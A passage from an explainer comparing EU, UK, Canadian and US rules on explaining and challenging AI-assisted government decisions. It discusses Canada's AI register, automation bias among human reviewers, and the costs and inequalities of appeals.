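| True reasons | The procedure actually applied | The AI's role and the decision's main elements (Article 86) | Information about the decision | A meaningful explanation | No such duty |
| Access to the record | One's own data | For authorities, not the person | One's own data | Left to other law | Left to other law |
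| Time and help | A reply within a month, usually | Nothing specific | A reply within a month, usually | Nothing specific | The process should not be needlessly burdensome |
| Independent reviewer | Someone at the same body, then a regulator or court | A regulator takes complaints (Article 85) but need not decide the case | Someone at the same body, then a regulator or court | Existing appeals | Human review, where appropriate |
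| Remedy | Right to contest; compensation through the courts | None for the individual | Right to contest; compensation through the courts | Whatever existing appeals offer | An appeal, where appropriate |
| Correction for others | A regulator can order changes | Risk assessment (Article 27) and orders from regulators | A regulator can order changes | Monitoring and published assessments | Monitoring; agencies must stop non-compliant uses |

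The AI Act gives people a wider right to an explanation than the GDPR does. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, they can ask for one whenever an office decides "on the basis of" the output of most kinds of high-risk system and they consider the effect on their health, safety or rights harmful. The right applies even when an official is involved in the decision. But the Act doesn't cover fixed rules, so somebody flagged by one would have to rely on the GDPR.

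The other articles mostly place duties on organisations. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires the bodies that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence and authority, and to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the likely effects on people's rights before it first uses a system, and to describe how it will handle complaints. These duties are in addition to the maker's conformity assessment.

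Hardly any of this helps Aoife yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules on classification, design and use to December 2027. When the delay was still a proposal, officials explained in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that Article 86 could already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

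The deadline is even later for systems already on the market. If a company first sells Aoife's classifier in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The extension also covers copies the company sells later. A department could buy the classifier in 2029, use it on Aoife right away, and owe her no explanation under the AI Act for more than a year.

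Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for AI systems. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the regulator must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. It doesn't have to rule on the complainant's own case. Some countries may not have a regulator to complain to. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from summer 2026, reports that Ireland and Italy had set up theirs but several other countries had yet to appoint the authorities they needed.

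Britain has moved from restricting fully automated decisions to allowing most of them with safeguards. The 2025 Act gives people information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest it. Unlike the GDPR's safeguards, these also cover decisions that a law authorises, which is an improvement for people who depend on public bodies. But they apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. An asylum caseworker who reads a faulty summary before ruling on a claim is probably involved enough to take the decision outside these safeguards. The claimant could still appeal to a tribunal against a refusal, but the Act would not entitle them to be told that the summary existed.

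Canada's directive goes further because it also covers software that only supports an official's decision. It requires departments to assess a system's impact before using it, publish the assessment, and explain decisions to the people affected. For the systems with the greatest impact, a person must make the final decision. But the directive creates no new way to appeal, and only requires departments to tell people about existing ones.

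In the United States, a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Its replacement, issued in April 2025, dropped that duty but kept human review and appeals for "high-impact" AI. Neither the American memorandum nor the Canadian directive is a statute, and a claimant generally can't sue simply because a department has ignored one of them.

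### What Canada's register leaves out

A public register could give people some of the notice they need before they know to ask for it. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* examines all 409 systems in it. The entries describe what each system does, who built it and what benefits the department expects, but they include much less about how officials use the results.

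The border agency's name-matching tool, for example, draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag travellers and goods. Its entry includes little about how officers review a flag. A traveller can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a search, so she doesn't know whose decision to challenge.

Many other entries mention no risk of error, even for software that classifies or summarizes documents. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results or recognize a failure. Almost a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. The study also found few completed impact assessments, although the directive requires departments to publish them. It cites separate research on 303 automated tools in Canada, only 4% of which had a public assessment.

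About 86% of the registered systems are for government employees, so the lack of detail about what those employees do is a serious weakness. However, many of these systems are office tools, such as translation software, that make no decisions about individuals. Some omissions may also be justified, for instance when details would help people evade border checks.

The register does not list Chinook, at least under its usual name. Immigration officers use this tool to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. The immigration ministry has described it as a spreadsheet tool that contains no AI. That may be an accurate reason for leaving it out, but the omission shows why a register limited to "AI" is a poor guide for applicants. Such a register would have left out Robodebt's averaging for the same reason.

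A more useful entry would tell people what the system can do to their case, which facts it uses, who can overrule it and how to object. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a short plain-language summary linked to fuller documents for researchers, with a log of changes. A parent could then learn from the log that HMRC had moved its payroll check in May 2025, instead of waiting for an auditor to discover the change.

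### Why a human reviewer can be a formality

Nearly all these laws rely at some point on a person to catch the computer's mistakes. That person may instead defer to the computer, a tendency called automation bias that researchers documented in aviation long before today's AI. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, its causes include tiredness, heavy workloads, complex tasks, poor training and the way a screen presents information. It also matters whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome.

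A reviewer with full legal power to overturn a computer's decisions may still have to finish 60 appeals in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes for each. She may be able to accept a decision by pressing a button, but have to write a page of reasons and get a manager's approval to overturn it. Under these conditions she will probably overturn few decisions, even if she is conscientious and understands automation bias.

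Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that makers will simply put a warning in the instructions. The office that uses the system also controls most of the causes of this bias, including the 60 appeals a day, but the article on the office's duties doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both the maker and the office should have to take measures that work, and that the technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people use AI.

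A system that constantly displays warnings that its results could be wrong may lead reviewers to reject good ones. People sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. Wrongly rejecting a result can also hurt a claimant.

Automation bias is hard to prove in an individual case. A reviewer who agreed with the computer may have been careless, or the computer may have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records of working conditions, such as when reviewers opened and closed each file. A reviewer who approved a 40-page file 15 seconds after opening it can't have read it.

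There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In one of their examples, software for choosing job applicants picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the software's maker treats as fair. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the software, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person proves nothing.

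An office could learn more by running an experiment. It could take 2,000 appeals and, in a random half, have reviewers record their own view before seeing the computer's result. Suppose these first views match the computer's result in 80% of cases, while decisions made after seeing the result match it in 95%. Seeing the result first has then probably changed about 150 of 1,000 decisions. Some of those changes may have corrected human mistakes. But if a careful check finds that the reviewers' first views were usually better where they differed from the computer's result, the office should hide that result until the reviewer has formed a view.

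Even the Act's modest duty may not apply to some systems. A maker can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for an official. This exception doesn't cover software that profiles people, so Aoife's classifier would remain high-risk, but a tool that summarizes interviews might qualify. Automation bias makes the exception risky, since officials may rely heavily on software that is only supposed to help them. The maker must document its assessment, but no regulator has to check it before the sale.

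### The case against wide rights of challenge

Every review takes time from staff who could be deciding new claims. American courts address this problem with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Judges consider how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much government money and staff time the safeguard would take.

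Suppose it costs HMRC £50 for someone to check each case properly before stopping a payment, and a mistaken stop costs a family £600. Checking all 23,794 enquiries in autumn 2025 would have cost about £1.2 million. About 14,000 of the families were eligible or had their cases dropped, so catching all those mistakes would have saved families about £8.4 million. If only 2% of the enquiries had been mistaken, the same checks would have saved them less than £300,000. The case for the checks therefore depends on the error rate, and an office that has never measured its error rate cannot justifiably say that they cost too much.

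The sum leaves out the risk that a family that misses its rent will lose its home. Most people would not accept a wrongful eviction to save the cost of a phone call. The sum also leaves out the wider value of a challenge to software, which Citron points out can be far greater than the amount at stake in one case. Paying an expert £20,000 would be absurd if it only recovered Maeve's £180, but well worth it if the expert found a fault that affects thousands of families.

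Delay is a more awkward objection, because one person's careful review can lengthen everybody else's wait. The Dutch recovery office shows that court deadlines and penalty payments don't necessarily help when there are too few staff. Continuing to pay claimants while they wait may protect them better. If HMRC kept paying Maeve until it had considered her reply, HMRC would bear the cost of the delay instead of her, and would have a reason to answer quickly. It would also pay some people who had emigrated, and might not recover all of that money, so this arrangement suits regular benefits with few ineligible claimants better than large one-off payments.

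Explanations can also help people cheat. Once HMRC tells claimants that a missing return flight raised suspicion, someone moving to Spain can buy a cheap return ticket and not use it. But a fact that anyone can fake for £30 is not very good evidence, and payroll records are harder to fake. An office can also tell a claimant which facts counted against her without publishing the exact threshold or the weight of every feature. It can investigate some claims at random too, and knowing how the model works doesn't help a cheat avoid those checks. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment offers a sensible approach to the hardest cases, because a regulator or judge, rather than the office, decides what must stay secret.

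The objection that appeals can increase inequality is harder to answer. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 1,000 well-off people and 1,000 poor people. If 40% of the well-off group and 10% of the poor group appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 600 well-off people and 900 poor people are still wrongly refused. The appeals correct 500 errors, but the remaining errors are no longer fairly distributed.

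Abolishing appeals would restore equality, but it would make some of the 2,000 people worse off and none better off. Free advice, forms in several languages and appeals by telephone would narrow the gap but hardly close it. People who still didn't appeal would need the errors in their cases corrected without having to ask.

### Challenges on behalf of many people

A collective challenge can help some people who could not bring one alone. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities brought a class action in Idaho after software cut their care budgets. The state had treated its formula as a trade secret, but the lawsuit forced it to disclose the formula, which let experts examine the data behind it. In 2016 a federal court held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The ruling protected thousands of people, including many who could never have paid for an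 expert themselves. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, so they don't all need to be experts in data protection.

Group lawsuits can be slow and expensive, as the one over Horizon was. They also require somebody to notice that the victims have something in common. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public record of appeals, which would help people notice this.

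An audit can start without a victim's complaint. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority. They can ask for these in accessible language and a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to compare many cases. But if a country has not appointed an authority, they have nobody to ask under the Act and must rely on any other powers they have. Auditors also need somebody who can act on their findings.

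None of the five sets of rules clearly requires an office that loses one person's challenge to look for everyone else with the same problem. This is the most useful duty that legislators could add, because the few appeals people bring would then also lead to corrections for those who don't appeal. Suppose that 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong refusals in the example had the same cause and were spread evenly between the two groups. An office that traced the cause after the first few appeals could correct all 1,400 before most of the people affected had found the appeal form.

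The search would be easy for data matches like HMRC's, because the program that picked out Maeve could list everyone else with a missing return flight and a weekly wage in Britain. It would be harder for the asylum summaries, where somebody would have to reread the transcripts from a sample of old cases.
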